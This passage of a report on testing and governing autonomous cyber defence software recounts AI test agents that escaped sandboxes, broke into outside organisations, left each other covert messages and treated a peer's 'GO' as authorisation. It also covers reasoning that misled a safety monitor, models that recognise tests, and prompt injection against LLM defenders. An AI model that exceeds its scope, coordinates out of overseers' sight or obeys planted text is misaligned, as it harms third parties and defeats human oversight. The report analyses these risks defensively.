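The attackers wasted many of their actions. About 40% of their scans for services covered machines they had already scanned, and 40–45% of their attempts to gain higher privileges were on machines where they already had them. When an attack on a service failed, they tended to repeat it. A decoy may work very well against such an attacker but much less well against a person who tries something else after the first failure.

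Both defenders also scored a perfect zero against the attacker that did nothing, because they waited on nearly every turn. This was an easy test of their judgement. Claypoole and colleagues list false alarms caused by ordinary users among the features that CAGE 4 added, so the CAGE 2 defenders probably had no false alerts to ignore. The network's connections, services and important machines also stayed the same in every episode. The study used only the official conditions, so it can't show how much worse either defender would perform elsewhere, but it identifies which conditions to change.

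### A ladder of checks

*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) describes test environments as a ladder, with abstract simulators that need few resources to run at the bottom and working networks at the top. The table extends this idea to network layouts, users and attackers. The trained defender stays the same throughout.

| Check | What changes | What a fall in performance would suggest |
|---|---|---|
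| Unseen layouts | Number of machines and their connections | The defender memorised its training network |
| Unseen user behaviour | Busier days, new software, different traffic | It learned too narrow an idea of normal activity |
| Unseen attackers | Goals, speed, reaction to the defender | It learned one opponent's habits |
| Emulation | Real operating systems and programs | It relied on a quirk of the simulator |
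| Representative hardware | The unit's own kind of equipment and security tools | The emulation left out delays, faults or other software |
| Silent running | Live alerts, but the software can't act | The test alerts didn't resemble real ones |

It makes sense to start with the quickest checks. Researchers can find a weakness in an afternoon by simulating unseen network layouts, whereas the same weakness might take weeks to find on hardware and be harder to explain. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) points out that there is no agreed way to measure how faithful a cyber environment is, so testers can report which checks a defender passed, but not that a range is "90% realistic".

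### Unseen layouts

A defence agent built on an ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, usually several for each machine. If someone adds a laptop to the network, the agent may have to be rebuilt and trained again. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* presents a set of extensions called TERLA that avoid this. TERLA turns the observed network into a graph and condenses it into 70 numbers, however many machines there are. The agent then chooses from five actions, such as rebuilding "the most compromised host", and a separate program uses the alerts to decide which machine that is.

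The researchers tested TERLA in CAGE 4. The last column of the table shows how much of the penalty for doing nothing each defender avoided.

| Defender | Mean score | Penalty avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | −6,650 | 0% |
| Random actions | −5,150 | 23% |
| Standard PPO agents | −2,825 | 58% |
| Five separate TERLA agents | −2,773 | 58% |
| One TERLA agent, copied to every segment | −2,048 | 69% |

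The TERLA agents acted on only 6–7% of turns, compared with about a third for the standard agents. The single agent probably did best because it trained on every segment. But it then defended those same segments in the same simulator. The experiment therefore shows that one agent can handle segments of different sizes, but not how well it would defend a network it had not trained on.

TERLA's score is also far from the best in CAGE 4. H-MARL Expert scores about −131, which avoids 98% of the penalty. The researchers point out that the leading entries used hand-written rules or shared information between agents, and were built to win the contest. TERLA also chooses targets crudely. If two machines look equally compromised, it picks the first on its list, so at the depot it might rebuild the payroll computer before the parts database.

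Britain's ARCD programme tested its agents on networks they had not seen. In the project with GPT-4's synthetic networks, the agents could defend the 20 that the researchers had held back, according to the *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) from Frazer-Nash, the engineering consultancy that led this part of the programme. According to a Frazer-Nash poster (2024), the project based its agents' observations and actions on real security tools, which should make a later move to a real network easier. In another project, agents trained on a network of 9 machines won 88.4% of the time on one with 50.

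These results are encouraging but hard to assess. The newsletter calls the 88.4% "indicative" and doesn't give the win rate on the larger network for a defender that did nothing. The 20 unseen networks also came from the same set of GPT-4 prompts as the training networks, so they may have closely resembled them.

Nyberg and colleagues took a stricter approach. They had built only one realistic network, so they trained their agents in a simulator and kept the real software for the test. Their agents identify machines by type and connections, so they can handle new machines without retraining. This solved the problem of changing layouts, but the agents still reacted too often to false alerts on the Swedish range.

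### The Thales detector and unfamiliar traffic

A network can also change without gaining or losing a machine. Hürten and colleagues tested this case with the four versions of traffic from the Thales gym. They trained one detector on each version and tested every detector on all four. Each detector was a neural network that used 26 measurements of a connection to classify it as harmless or as one of four stages of an attack.

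They measured performance with the F1 score, which for a single category is:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of connections the detector correctly put in the category, FP is the number it wrongly put there, and FN is the number it missed. A perfect detector scores 1.

The four detectors scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on the kind of traffic they had trained on. The baseline detector did best, and many of its mistakes were fairly harmless because an analyst would still have received an alert. It mistook 21.4% of the connections that prepared stolen files for clean-up, and 27.8% of clean-up connections for preparation.

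The table shows this detector's results on the other versions. TCP is the protocol that carries most web and file traffic, while address lookups generally use another protocol, UDP.

| Test traffic | Connections using TCP | F1 score | Share of baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 79% | 0.88 | 100% |
| Realistic timing | 82% | 0.82 | 93% |
| Longer run | 80% | 0.83 | 94% |
| Address lookups | 9% | 0.27 | 31% |

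The detector still worked well when attacks became rarer. On the version with realistic timing, it missed no malicious connections, while the detector trained on that version missed 1.5%. This supports training on an artificially high share of attacks. But when web browsers flooded the network with harmless lookups, the F1 score fell by 69%.

A detector trained on the lookup-heavy traffic scored at least 0.74 on it, so the collapse came from unfamiliar traffic. Researchers can fix this case by adding lookups to the training data, but it is much harder to anticipate every software update that might change a network's background traffic.

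An F1 score of 0.27 doesn't show whether the detector missed attacks or raised false alerts, and the depot's staff would need to know. The lookup-heavy version contained about 2,660 malicious connections and 235,000 harmless ones. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would produce about 2,350 false alerts, almost one for every malicious connection.

The experiment tested only a detector. The software didn't choose responses or repair machines, so the scores can't show what would have happened to the users. A defender that disconnected a machine at every alert might have shut down the office, while one that was slower to disconnect machines might have done little harm. All four versions used the same emulated network and attack sequence, so even the good transfer scores cover only modest changes. Hürten and colleagues plan to compare their data with real traffic.

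### Attackers that adapt

The same defence can have opposite effects on different attackers. Du and Kiekintveld use two scripted intruders that react differently to a suspected decoy. One leaves at the first suspicious sign, so a decoy that uses few resources can protect the machine. The other keeps going if the target looks valuable, and the defender has to contain it. The defender tries to infer from its observations which intruder it faces. Du and Kiekintveld tested it against only these two, and neither changes its strategy in response to the defence.

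A harder test is to freeze the defender and train a new attacker specifically to beat it. BAE Systems did this for ARCD with CAGE 2 defenders. Suppose L(d, a) is the average damage that attacker a does against defender d. If a₀ is the attacker in the original test and a* is the one trained against the defender, then:

exploitability = L(d, a*) − L(d, a₀)

Frazer-Nash reports that the defender that won CAGE 2 was "highly exploitable". The learned attackers were a greater threat to it than the scripted ones, although the newsletter gives no figures. Winning the contest was therefore poor evidence of how the defender would perform against a determined opponent. The method can also miss weaknesses, because a new attacker that does little damage may have faced a strong defender or may have been poorly trained.

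#### Training both sides

Researchers can use the new attacker to improve the defender, then train another attacker against the improved version. If they keep only the latest pair, the defender may lose the ability to stop earlier attackers. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) describes double oracle, a method that keeps every attacker and defender policy. In each round, the researchers find the best mixture of existing policies for each side, train a new policy for each side against the opponent's mixture, and add both new policies to the collection.

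Here is a small example with invented numbers, which show how many parts requests the depot loses in a mission.

| | Fast attacker | Slow attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Defender that guards the database | 20 | 100 |
| Defender that searches office computers | 80 | 30 |

Training might begin with the first defender facing the fast attacker, for a loss of 20. A new attacker then learns to move slowly, which raises the loss to 100. A new defender learns to search the office computers and cuts that loss to 30, but its loss against the fast attacker would be 80. If the depot uses the first defender with probability p and the new one otherwise, its expected loss is 80 − 60p against the fast attacker and 30 + 70p against the slow one. These are equal when p is 5/13, or about 38%. The expected loss is then about 57 against either attacker, compared with a worst case of 80 for the better of the two defenders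 alone.

A commander might dislike this mixture, because on a bad day the depot could lose 100 requests. The guarantee also covers only the attackers in the table. In theory, if each new policy is the best possible reply, the process ends with a mixture that no attacker in the game can exploit. In a large network game, researchers can only approximate that reply through reinforcement learning, so this result is no longer guaranteed. A simulated attacker also can't use methods that the simulator doesn't include.

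BAE developed a related method and found that it made defenders less exploitable. Frazer-Nash mentions two bottlenecks: training each new opponent takes a long time, and every new policy has to play against all the old ones. With ten defenders, ten attackers and 30 trials for each pair, testing on a range where each trial takes 2.5 hours would take 7,500 hours, or more than ten months. This kind of training therefore has to happen mostly in simulation, and the finished defender still has to pass the later checks.

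### Moving to emulation and hardware

ARCD's transfer from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE is the most relevant public trial for defence, because QinetiQ judged the agents by success criteria based on four mission objectives. It measured how the system performed with no attack and no defence, how much harm the attacks did, and how well the agent recovered the network. Unlike the Swedish team, QinetiQ also ran the agent when nobody was attacking, to find out whether the agent itself harmed the mission.

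QinetiQ has published the method but no scores, so outsiders know that the transfer was possible but not how much of their performance the agents kept. It also reports the differences in set-up and says that more varied training could make the agents more robust. According to Frazer-Nash, PalisAIDE was a virtual range on Microsoft's cloud service by early 2025, so the trial probably used emulation rather than military equipment.

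Other ARCD projects did move from simulation to equipment. One put a team of trained agents on a stand-in for the system that controls machinery on Royal Navy ships. Dstl wrote software that sat between the agents and the equipment to reduce the differences from the simulator. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) calls this the first demonstration of autonomous cyber defence in a representative military industrial control system. A second project connected an agent to an experimental drone and began field trials. The public accounts describe successful deployment and integration, but they don't include a failure rate or a comparison with doing nothing.

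Testing on real equipment also makes it harder to tell which actions the agent took. Commercial security products may isolate a machine or stop a program without instructions from the agent. If testers don't log which software took each action, they may credit the agent with something a product did.

Du and Kiekintveld avoid the move from simulator to emulator by training directly on an emulated network of eight machines. An episode lasts about eight minutes, so three days of training on one network allow only about 500 episodes. Their agent makes up for this by learning a model of how the network behaves and practising mostly on that model's predictions. After three days, it lost about half as much per episode as two standard learning methods with the same computing power. Their "operational network" is a test network running real software, without real users or attackers. Training on it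 avoids the simulator's quirks, but the test network still differs from the depot.

### Silent running beside the operators

Before letting defender software act, the depot can connect it to live alerts, block all its commands and record what it would have done. The operators work as usual and don't see its recommendations. If the software would have disconnected the parts database five times in a quiet month, depot staff can review each case to find out what triggered it.

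This is the best check for false alerts, because the users and their traffic are real. It is a weak check of how well the software stops attacks, because serious attacks are rare, and if the operators contain one first, nobody learns whether the software would have succeeded. The software also never observes the results of its own decisions. If it recommends disconnecting a laptop and nobody does, the alert continues and the software may repeat the recommendation every minute. Testers should count those repeats as a single mistaken decision.

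A natural next step, once the silent period is over, is to show operators the recommendations. Testers should wait until then because operators who can see the advice may start to follow it, and their decisions would no longer be an independent comparison. The TERLA paper proposes an advisory trial on an emulated network with a real intrusion detector. The drone project's agent can also recommend containment steps to an operator who isn't a cyber specialist. Nobody appears to have published results from silent running for the learned defenders in CAGE, ARCD or the Swedish trial.

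### Language models that recognise tests

Some language models can detect that they are in a test, or at least flag the possibility. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's new model flagged this possibility more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

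Anthropic's finding came from a setting other than depot defence, but a test network can contain many clues that it is a test. All its machines may have been set up on the same morning, and its clerks may never mistype a password. If an LLM agent were more careful whenever it suspected a test, it would shut down fewer healthy servers in trials than in service. Testers can remove the obvious clues, but they can't be sure they have found them all. They can also compare how often the agent intervenes after similar alerts on the test network and during silent running. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the trial results, whatever its cause.

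### What a readiness claim has to state

"The defender passed its tests" could describe anything from one simulated network to a month at the depot. A useful claim names the version of the software, the networks, the users, the attackers, the environment and the measure of success. With invented figures, it might read:

Version 2.3 kept the supply of parts at 20 or more requests an hour in all 300 two-hour trials. The trials used emulated copies of the depot's network, with 8 to 15 office computers and 1 to 10 false alerts a day. The attackers were four scripted intruders and three that had trained against this version. None of these layouts or attackers had appeared in the defender's training. In 30 days of silent running at the depot, it would have interrupted the parts database twice without good reason. We did not test it over the satellite link or against an intruder who waits longer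 than two hours.

A commander who expects to depend on the satellite link can see that the claim doesn't cover it. The 300 trials also rule out a failure rate above 1% only for the mix of attackers and conditions tested. An enemy who studies the defender may choose the worst condition every time, so the testers should also report results for each attacker separately.

The claim should also list the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new version of the defender or new equipment. The Thales result is a good reason to include changes in ordinary traffic, which a unit might not otherwise consider a security matter. The depot can monitor its mix of traffic and rerun the simulated checks automatically after each update. If the traffic moves outside the tested range or the scores fall, the testers should repeat the emulated trials before the commander relies on the old result.

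## How delegated cyber action goes wrong

A readiness claim covers only the conditions testers thought to include. Outside those conditions, software with authority over a live network can fail in at least six ways. It can cause an outage, be manipulated by an attacker, act beyond its assigned scope, trigger other automated systems, come under an attacker's control, or leave its operators unable to explain or reverse what it did.

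Armed forces have only begun to use autonomous defenders and publish little about them. The clearest public cases of these failures on live systems therefore involve either ordinary security software or AI agents whose hacking skills companies were testing.

| Failure | Best public evidence | What people have so far only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Outage caused by the defender | Live systems, with ordinary security software; laboratory, with autonomous defenders | A serious outage caused by an autonomous defender in service |
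| Manipulation | Laboratory, with instructions planted in text | Provoked overreaction or poisoned data on a military network |
| Action outside the assigned scope | Live systems, with agents under test for attack skills | The same behaviour by a defensive agent |
| Interaction | Live systems, among one company's test agents; laboratory, with conflicting commands | Chain reactions between different organisations' defences |
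| Compromise of the defender | Live systems, with ordinary network software | An attacker taking over an autonomous defender |
| Loss of understanding | Live systems, in the investigations of the 2026 test incidents | Operators losing track of a defender in combat |

### Outages caused by the defender

Autonomous defence software can stop a mission even when there is no intruder. If it isolates a depot's login server because of a false alert, orders, parts and transport bookings all stop at the same time.

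This failure is easy to produce in the laboratory. On the Swedish range, every active program did more damage than the attack it was fighting. In the best-known example on live networks, which involved much simpler software, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers around the world in July 2024. One mistake reached all those machines because they ran the same privileged program, although no agent made a decision. An autonomous defender installed at every base would carry a similar risk, because each copy would tend to react in the same way to the same misleading data.

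A wrong action can also help an attacker. Dotterrer and colleagues warn that defensive agents may disrupt friendly systems and create gaps that adversaries can exploit. For example, the depot's defender might rebuild a server from an old copy that lacks a recent patch.

Timing is the best clue in the logs to whether the defender caused the outage. If it did, parts requests start to fail just after its command, and the machine has no other trace of an intruder. Staff can check the timing only if the defender's commands and the service records use the same clock.

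One safeguard is to make every isolation expire unless a person renews it. At the depot's normal rate, a false alert that isolates the database for ten minutes delays about seven parts requests. Without the time limit, a mistake that nobody notices for three hours delays 120. But a real intruder also gets the connection back after ten minutes if no analyst has renewed the isolation.

Another safeguard is a cap on how many machines the defender can isolate, such as two every ten minutes. The cap would stop the defender from shutting down the whole depot over one bad update to its detector. But an intruder who took over a machine every two minutes would control five after ten minutes, and the defender could isolate only two of them.

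### Manipulation by an attacker

If the defender isolates any machine that looks compromised, an attacker may be able to stop the parts database by making it look compromised, without breaking into it. Two alerts in a row are normally strong evidence of a compromise, but they are worthless if somebody is setting off both on purpose.

There is no well-documented public case of anyone doing this to an autonomous military defender. The argument rests on two premises: defenders react readily to false alerts, and they get little testing against opponents who exploit that. According to *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration*, companies are increasingly adopting AI-based response systems that nobody has rigorously tested against adaptive attackers.

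A provoked reaction might show up as a burst of similar alerts about one important machine, without the changed files or unusual logins that a real break-in often leaves. The depot could require an alert from a second, different kind of sensor before the defender isolates anything important. Suppose each sensor catches 80% of compromises and has a 5% chance of a false alert, and their errors are independent. Requiring both cuts the chance of a false alarm to 0.25%, but also cuts the share of real compromises that trigger isolation to 64%.

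#### Poisoned data

A detector that retrains on the depot's own traffic also trains on the activity of any intruder already on the network, and may gradually learn to treat that activity as normal. Alerts would become rarer, which staff could easily mistake for an improvement.

To check for poisoning, staff can run every new version of the detector on a fixed set of recorded attacks. This would reveal a general decline but could miss a change that hides only one intruder's methods. A stricter policy is to retrain only on data that a specialist has reviewed. But reviews take time, and a detector with out-of-date training data can fail on new traffic, as the Thales detector did. Researchers have demonstrated poisoning in many kinds of machine learning, but its use against an autonomous defender in service is still hypothetical.

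#### Instructions planted in text

LLM agents read text that attackers can write, such as log entries, file names and emails. The model receives this text in the same stream as its operator's instructions. Planting instructions in such text is called prompt injection.

Conventional computers have hardware boundaries between programs and data. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that a language model has no equivalent, so it has no principled way to tell a command from text it should only process. They cite a 2025 paper in which researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past 12 recently published defences with success rates above 90%. This was a laboratory result and did not involve a network defender. A network defender may be more exposed than most software, because much of its job is to read material that intruders have left behind.

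An operator might notice that the agent read text from outside and soon afterwards took an action that no alert explains. The agent might also treat a log entry as an order in its written reasons.

The depot can limit the damage by separating reading from acting. One agent reads the raw logs but has no tools. It fills in a fixed form with the machine, the type of alert and its confidence, and a second agent chooses an action using only that form. Text planted in the logs can still corrupt the form, but it can't directly instruct the agent that has the tools. But the second agent loses details that don't fit the form, and the ability to use such details is a main reason for choosing a language model.

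### Action outside the assigned scope

An agent exceeds its scope when it acts on systems, accounts or people that its task didn't include. The strongest evidence comes from tests in which companies told their agents to attack practice targets.

#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of how well several models could break into software. The models ran with reduced safeguards, on machines that should have had no internet access. In July 2026 they used previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took over part of an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal, and gained full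 control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer but kept going because they had read that the test also checked how they found it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

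#### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

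In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Four runs attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude published a harmful package in a public software library. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Claude then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the attack, it usually continued.

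A fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious.

These accounts come from the companies responsible, which have an interest in how outsiders interpret them. However, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research published their own report on OpenAI's incident, and Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents.

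#### What this means for a defender

None of these agents was defending a network, so the incidents can't show how often a defender would exceed its scope. But a defender could meet a similar obstacle. Suppose the depot's agent traces an intrusion to a transport contractor's server. If its only instruction is to stop the attack, it might use a stored password to log in and shut the server down. The contractor could lose deliveries for other customers, and the depot would have interfered with a computer it had no right to access.

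Early signs include connections to unfamiliar addresses, the use of accounts that nobody issued to the agent, and heavy traffic on a shared service. OpenAI's agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, but their activity didn't cause an outage of the shared service until 39 days later. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

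Clear instructions help with some models. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But stronger evidence that the systems were real made little difference to the actions of Claude Mythos 5, which published the harmful package, until that evidence became unambiguous.

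The software around a model also affects its behaviour. In later tests, OpenAI found that the standing instructions and controls from its public products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. That reduction comes from a test written after the incident, so it may not carry over to situations OpenAI hasn't thought of.

Network equipment should therefore enforce the defender's scope by blocking every address and account outside an approved list, whatever the agent decides. The defender then can't follow an intruder into the contractor's server, even when that would help, so the depot needs an agreement with the contractor about who will act and how quickly. This case fits the maxim "all defensive problems are political problems", which Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) quotes in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*.

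### Automated systems that set one another off

Several systems can each follow their rules and still stop the depot. Suppose a recovery agent rebuilds the parts database from a clean copy that lacks one patch. A patching tool installs the patch and restarts the server. A detector flags the unexpected restart, and a containment agent isolates the machine. The recovery agent then rebuilds it from the same unpatched copy, and the cycle repeats, leaving the database unavailable until somebody breaks the loop.

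The CAGE 4 defenders that were too busy to carry out a supervisor's orders are a milder laboratory example.

OpenAI's incident shows how agents can influence one another on live systems. OpenAI had meant many of the agents to work separately, but they began leaving messages for each other on the shared service. They divided up the work, and some dropped their own tasks to help what they called a "swarm". One agent paused after noting that it shouldn't harm real systems outside the exercise. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. The second agent had no power to authorise this, so its message also closely resembled a planted instruction.

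Other agents recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to take part. The group was also badly coordinated. One agent complained that another's traffic was blocking its own work and that its requests to pause had gone unanswered.

The evidence for chain reactions between organisations is much weaker. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) warns of autonomous systems that interact at machine speed with little human oversight. Its example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents on which about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million accounts. A badly configured database there exposed 1.5 million access tokens. This was an ordinary data leak, so it is poor evidence of a chain reaction. The example better supports the paper's other argument, that responsibility becomes hard to trace when each person runs nearly 90 agents on average.

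Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes a British plan in which individual organisations would control their own defensive agents, and the agents would communicate securely with one another. Although a warning from the first victim could protect all the others, a false one could make them all disconnect the same supplier within minutes.

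Operators can spot a loop by looking for commands from different systems that alternate on one machine, especially if the pattern repeats without any new outside event. To prevent loops, the depot can send all automatic changes through one queue and require a person's approval for a second change to the same machine within 30 minutes. But the queue can also fail, and an intruder who returns after ten minutes may have 20 minutes before the defender can act without approval. Testers also need to run trials with every automated system switched on, because testing the defender alone can't reveal a loop.

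### Compromise of the defender itself

An autonomous defender needs to read most of the network's logs and may need permission to isolate or rebuild any machine. An attacker who takes control of the defender gains the same access and permissions, and could, for instance, order it to rebuild every server at the depot.

Attackers have already exploited trusted management software. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden a back door in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, which thousands of organisations had installed. That software was not autonomous, but an autonomous defender would be at least as attractive a target because it can change the network as well as monitor it.

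LLM agents have another weak point in the software that connects them to their tools. Many use a common standard for this, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Dotterrer and colleagues explain that an attacker who controls an MCP server can alter the data an agent receives and the tools it uses. This can affect every agent that relies on the server. They describe a known type of weakness, not an attack on a deployed defender.

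Attackers also target access keys. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A key that controlled the software defending a military network would be far more valuable to an attacker.

A compromised defender can be hard to spot because it may go quiet, much as it would on a safe network. Staff can test it by setting off harmless alerts at random times and checking that it responds. They should also look for changes made with the defender's account that don't match any decision in its records. The records have to be on a machine that the defender can't alter, or an attacker could delete the evidence.

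The main safeguard is to give the software less power. Guidance by the NCSC and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, as summarised by CyberMaterial, lists excessively broad access among the dangers of AI agents. At the depot, the software that reads logs could have read-only access, and the software that rebuilds servers could receive a temporary password for one machine at a time. An attacker would then have to compromise several components. But the service that issues the passwords adds a delay to every action, and if it fails during an attack, the defender can't rebuild anything.

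### Loss of understanding

After an incident, the depot's operators need to know what the defender did, why it did it and how to undo it. A learned policy outputs actions without reasons, and the reasons a language model generates may not explain its behaviour.

Anthropic's investigation is the best evidence of this. In July it judged its incidents to be closer to operational failures than to model faults, largely because Claude had kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, concluding that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results from the incident, without the preceding events, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude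 believed based on what Claude wrote.

Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic tested. The monitor reads a model's reasoning after a run and looks for reckless behaviour. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

Organisations can also lose track of what their own staff know. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message system and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled the outage of the shared service in early July didn't know the message system existed. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had created a new message system. The staff had repaired the damage without finding its cause. The same could easily happen at a depot where one shift sees a strange alert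 and the next restarts the server.

A practical check is to pick ten of the defender's past actions at random and ask operators to explain each one from the records and reverse it on a copy of the network. If they can do this for only six, the commander learns before an emergency that operators may be unable to explain or undo many of the defender's actions.

Records should include what the defender observed, what it did and which version was running. Investigators can then rerun a decision with one alert removed to see whether the action changes, much as Anthropic did with Claude. The defender should also copy the machine before rebuilding it, so that staff can recover recent orders and examine the intrusion. Copying a 500-gigabyte server at one gigabyte a second takes more than eight minutes, and the intruder may stay active during that time unless the defender isolates the machine first.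 The copy contains everything on the server, so it needs as much protection as the original.

### The test range as a hazard

Testing a defender properly requires a capable attacker, and a cyber range that contains one can endanger other networks. OpenAI and Anthropic both switched off safeguards to measure what their models could do.

The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a routine cyber test in which agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not think they had caused any real harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, but the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told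 them what they must not do online. METR has scanned its own evaluations and, as of August, had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was one in 12, but the set-ups differed, and AISI counted any unsanctioned action, whereas Anthropic counted actual break-ins. Even the lower rate would produce about four incidents in 100,000 trials. Automated testing makes that many trials practical, so the safety of a cyber range can't depend on harmful runs being rare.

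Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The table lists the main practices and the likely burden of each on a military range.

| Practice | What it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seal the range from the internet and check it before every evaluation | A connection that everyone believes is closed | Preparation time; fewer realistic outside services |
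| Have the model look for ways out first, under close supervision and without internet access | Flaws in the range itself | Extra staff, and ideally a second sealed range |
| Confirm that every task has a solution | Agents that look elsewhere when they are stuck | Harder to write very difficult or open-ended tests |
| State the limits as instructions, such as "do not access the internet" | False statements that lead an agent to treat real systems as simulated | More obvious to the agent that it is in a test |
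| Monitor each run live and end it if the agent leaves its scope | Harm that staff would otherwise discover weeks later | False alarms that interrupt valid trials |

If the monitor ends a trial because the defender left its scope, testers should record the trial as a failure rather than discard it.

Live monitoring could have made a large difference at OpenAI. The company had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

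These measures have slowed both companies' work. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. Even before the July disclosures, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI paused part of its training, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. A defence programme would similarly have to choose between suspending its readiness trials and running them on a range it no longer trusts.

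#### The European Commission's response

By 6 December 2026, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information but had not announced a formal investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the inquiry on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission's AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

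In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers have disputed the Act's reach. Whatever the Commission decides, the Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so armed forces will have to write and enforce containment rules for their own ranges.

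## Deciding how much authority to give the software

Even with good trial results and safeguards, a commander has to decide which actions defence software may take without approval. If the depot's software can do anything by itself, it may cause an outage that nobody chose. Requiring approval for every action would lose much of the speed that justified buying the software. Commanders can avoid both problems by setting its authority separately for each action.

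### Four levels of authority

| Level | What the software does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommends an action for a person to carry out | Nothing happens |
| Act after approval | Prepares an action and carries it out once a person agrees | Nothing happens |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless a person objects | The action goes ahead |
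| Act alone within limits | Acts immediately and reports afterwards | The action has already happened |

The last column matters most during an attack, when staff are likely to miss messages. If the software needs approval and no analyst responds, the intruder stays in place. If the software acts unless an analyst vetoes it, a missed message can let it take a machine offline over a false alert. A veto works best when someone is on watch and the waiting time is short. For example, if an intruder needs ten minutes to reach another machine, a two-minute veto period leaves eight minutes to stop the spread.

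### Choosing a level for each action

How much authority the software should have depends on whether staff can undo the action, how many people it affects, how much harm a delay would do, and how confident the software is that the attack is real. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) lists the five factors in a similar framework from Britain's NCSC: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Urgency isn't among them, probably because the framework measures the risk of automating an action, and urgency is a reason to accept that risk.

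A simple calculation shows how these factors interact. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, h the harm from each minute of delay if it is, and t the minutes an analyst takes to respond. Let c be the harm from acting on a false alert, and q the share of false alerts that the analyst would catch. Waiting for approval costs an average of p × h × t through delay and saves (1 − p) × c × q by preventing mistakes. The software should therefore act alone when:

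p × h × t > (1 − p) × c × q, or p > cq / (ht + cq)

This assumes that the action is worth taking and that the analyst never refuses a justified one. The table applies the formula to three actions at the depot, with invented losses counted in parts requests. In peacetime the analyst responds in five minutes and catches 80% of false alerts. In a conflict, with many alerts arriving at once, the analyst takes 30 minutes and catches 30%.

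| Action | Cost of a false alert | Cost of each minute's delay | Act alone in peace if p exceeds | Act alone in conflict if p exceeds |
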